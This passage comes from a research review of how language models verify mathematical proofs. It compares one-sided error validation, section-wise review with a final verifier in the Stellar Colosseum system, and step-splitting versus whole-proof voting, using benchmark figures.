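The design is based on the idea that judging a specific objection is easier than deciding whether a solution is correct. In version A of the worked example, an evaluator looking for errors has to decide how carefully to check each line. If someone objects that (x + 3)(x − 2) does not equal x² − x − 6, the evaluator only has to multiply out the brackets. For version B, the objection would be that nobody checked −2 in the original equation, and the evaluator could settle it with one substitution.

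The validator's instructions narrow its task further. It must restate the disputed claim as the solution uses it and check that any counterexample satisfies all the claim's assumptions. It then decides separately whether a real fault is serious enough to reject the solution, following a written standard for each benchmark. Leaving out a difficult argument counts as a substantial fault in an olympiad solution, but it can count as minor in a research proof if the author states the claim and gives a coherent route to it. Such a standard could also have helped the mathematicians who all found the same gap in a student's proof but disagreed about whether it mattered.

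The researchers measured the difference with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed item gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen sound one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the research proofs, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors, with 15 votes for each score.

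These two figures are less comparable than they look, because they are based on ranking different things. The first compares 59 flawed solutions with 35 correct ones, using human labels. The second compares substantial objections with baseless or minor ones, using labels from GPT-6 Astra, which had audited the same objections. Many of the baseless objections may be easy to dismiss, and two models that read the same written objection may well agree for the same reasons. The second figure also excludes any error that the proposer never found.

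The detection rates are better evidence, since OSVerify and voting judged the same solutions with the same labels, but they also show the limits of the idea. On Hard2Verify, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports that the untrained validator confirmed errors in practically every flawed solution where the proposer had found a real one. In the remaining misses, about 15% of the flawed solutions, the proposer had not found a real error. A better validator cannot help with those, and because one model plays both roles, the system probably cannot detect some errors at all.

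### Reviewing sections and then the assembled proof

Stellar Colosseum, which Lin and colleagues published in September 2026, writes long proofs as well as checking them. It has produced drafts of 46 and 75 pages for a single problem. Once it has settled on a strategy, it works as follows:

1. A model divides the proof into sections and records which earlier sections each one may use.
2. For each section, the model writes several versions, criticises them and merges them. A reviewer compares the result with the section's assigned task and the sections it relies on. If the section fails, the model rewrites only that section.
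3. The program assembles the proof. A final verifier then reads the original problem and the complete text, along with short records of the earlier reviews.
4. If the final verifier rejects the proof, the model revises the affected sections or the outline, and the verifier reads the whole proof again. If the strategy itself has failed, the system goes back to looking for another one.

The system generates 16 assessments of the proof, uses other calls to criticise them, and merges them in stages into a final verdict. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, because the merging is not a vote.

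The final pass is needed mainly because section reviewers work from tasks set by the plan. Suppose the theorem is about all graphs, but the plan limits section 2 to connected graphs and assigns no section to extend the result. If section 2 proves the connected case, its reviewer will rightly pass it. Someone can find the gap only by comparing the finished proof with the original theorem. The final verifier is instructed to make this comparison and warned that a section's approval is not itself a proof.

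The final pass also checks for the assembly faults described earlier, such as definitions that differ between sections. Revision makes these faults more likely, because a change to one section can alter what later sections need to prove. The final verifier must also keep checking after it finds a fatal gap, so that the next revision can fix all the defects at once.

A false alarm does less harm here than in a filter, because the system revises a rejected proof instead of discarding it. It can still do harm, though. Huang and colleagues saw the model introduce errors into some correct solutions in their own revision loop.

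Lin and colleagues tested the system on TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from theoretical computer science papers. An automatic grader with access to the reference proof marked the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% of the theorems alone and 54.0% with Stellar Colosseum. That improvement reflects the entire system, including its long search for a strategy and its many attempts at each section. They did not test the system without the final pass. The only component they removed for comparison was a tool that runs code, in a test on 222 programming problems. The system solved 218 with the tool and 213 without it.

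The closest thing to a test of the final verifier is choosing between two finished proofs of each theorem, one from the Gemini 3.1 Pro run and one from a Gemini 3.7 Flash run.

| How the proof was chosen | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Always the proof from Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal verifier decides | 64.7% |
| Eight critiques by Gemini 3.7 Flash decide | 71.0% |
| Perfect choice | 77.3% |

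Using the internal verifier's verdict gained almost ten points over always taking the Flash proof, so the verdict is clearly informative. Using eight fresh critiques of the Gemini 3.1 Pro proof did better still. The system submitted that proof if at least five of the eight critiques judged it correct, and submitted the Flash proof otherwise. The majority vote was evidently useful for choosing between two candidates, but the improvement over the internal verifier could come from using a different model or from using eight critiques.

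### What splitting, repetition and the second look each contribute

Splitting a proof, without any review of the objections, can do more harm than good. Mahdavi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b divide 429 proofs into steps and judge each step in a separate call, with the step highlighted. They accepted a proof only if every step passed. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply these rates:

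| Method | Flawed proofs rejected | Correct proofs accepted | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole proof | 92% | 79% | 85 |
| A verdict on every step | 99% | 36% | 53 |

Both methods used a majority of five judgements. Splitting caught more flawed proofs, but under the any-flag rule the evaluator rejected too many correct proofs to be useful to anyone who wanted to keep them. Progressive checking rejected far fewer correct proofs, perhaps because it cuts a proof into at most four pieces in three rounds and the model is prompted to pass errors that are easy to fix.

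OSVerify's results suggest that splitting works better when a validator reviews the objections. With 16 validation votes throughout, allowing deeper splits raised detection, but most of the gain came by a depth of two and further depth made little difference. Deeper splits presumably help more with longer solutions. Many Putnam solutions were not split as deeply as the limit allowed, while the research proofs were much longer.

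But going from depth zero to depth two also raises the number of searches from one to as many as seven. The researchers found that searching the whole solution more than once uncovers further errors, so the extra searches probably account for some of the gain. The missing experiment would have the proposer search the whole solution seven times, send the results to the same validator, and compare the outcome with one search of each piece. Until someone runs it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from splitting the solution and how much comes from searching more times.

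The contribution of the second look is easier to see because the researchers could change the validator while keeping the proposed errors fixed. On the research proofs, with no false rejections allowed, raising the number of validation votes from 10 to 30 increased detection from 38.7% to 56.5% with gpt-oss-120b and from 13.6% to 52.3% with GPT-5-mini. These figures are unstable because, under this limit, a single persuasive but mistaken objection to one of the 35 correct proofs can determine the threshold. With a 10% limit on false rejections, extra votes soon stopped helping.

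Detection rates also rose when the validator was added to other methods. On Hard2Verify, it raised the rate of a multi-agent debate from 78.8% to 84.6% at the 5% limit, though this version also split the solutions. The method from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* already split them, and the validator raised its rate from 89.6% to 94.4%, or about eight more flawed solutions out of 163. That method also did worse than its baseline when its developers removed its own review of the flags. I think reviewing the flags has the best support of the three ingredients, mainly because it lets the search flag more possible errors without causing too many false alarms.

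Even so, nobody has tested all the combinations. Huang and colleagues did not add a second look to either repeated or progressive checks, or compare the two at the same false-rejection rate. Every version of OSVerify gave the validator the full solution, so it would help to know how the validator does when it sees only the disputed passage. A useful test of Stellar Colosseum would remove the final pass, use that computation for more section reviews, and have experts count the proofs in which every section is sound but the theorem remains unproved.
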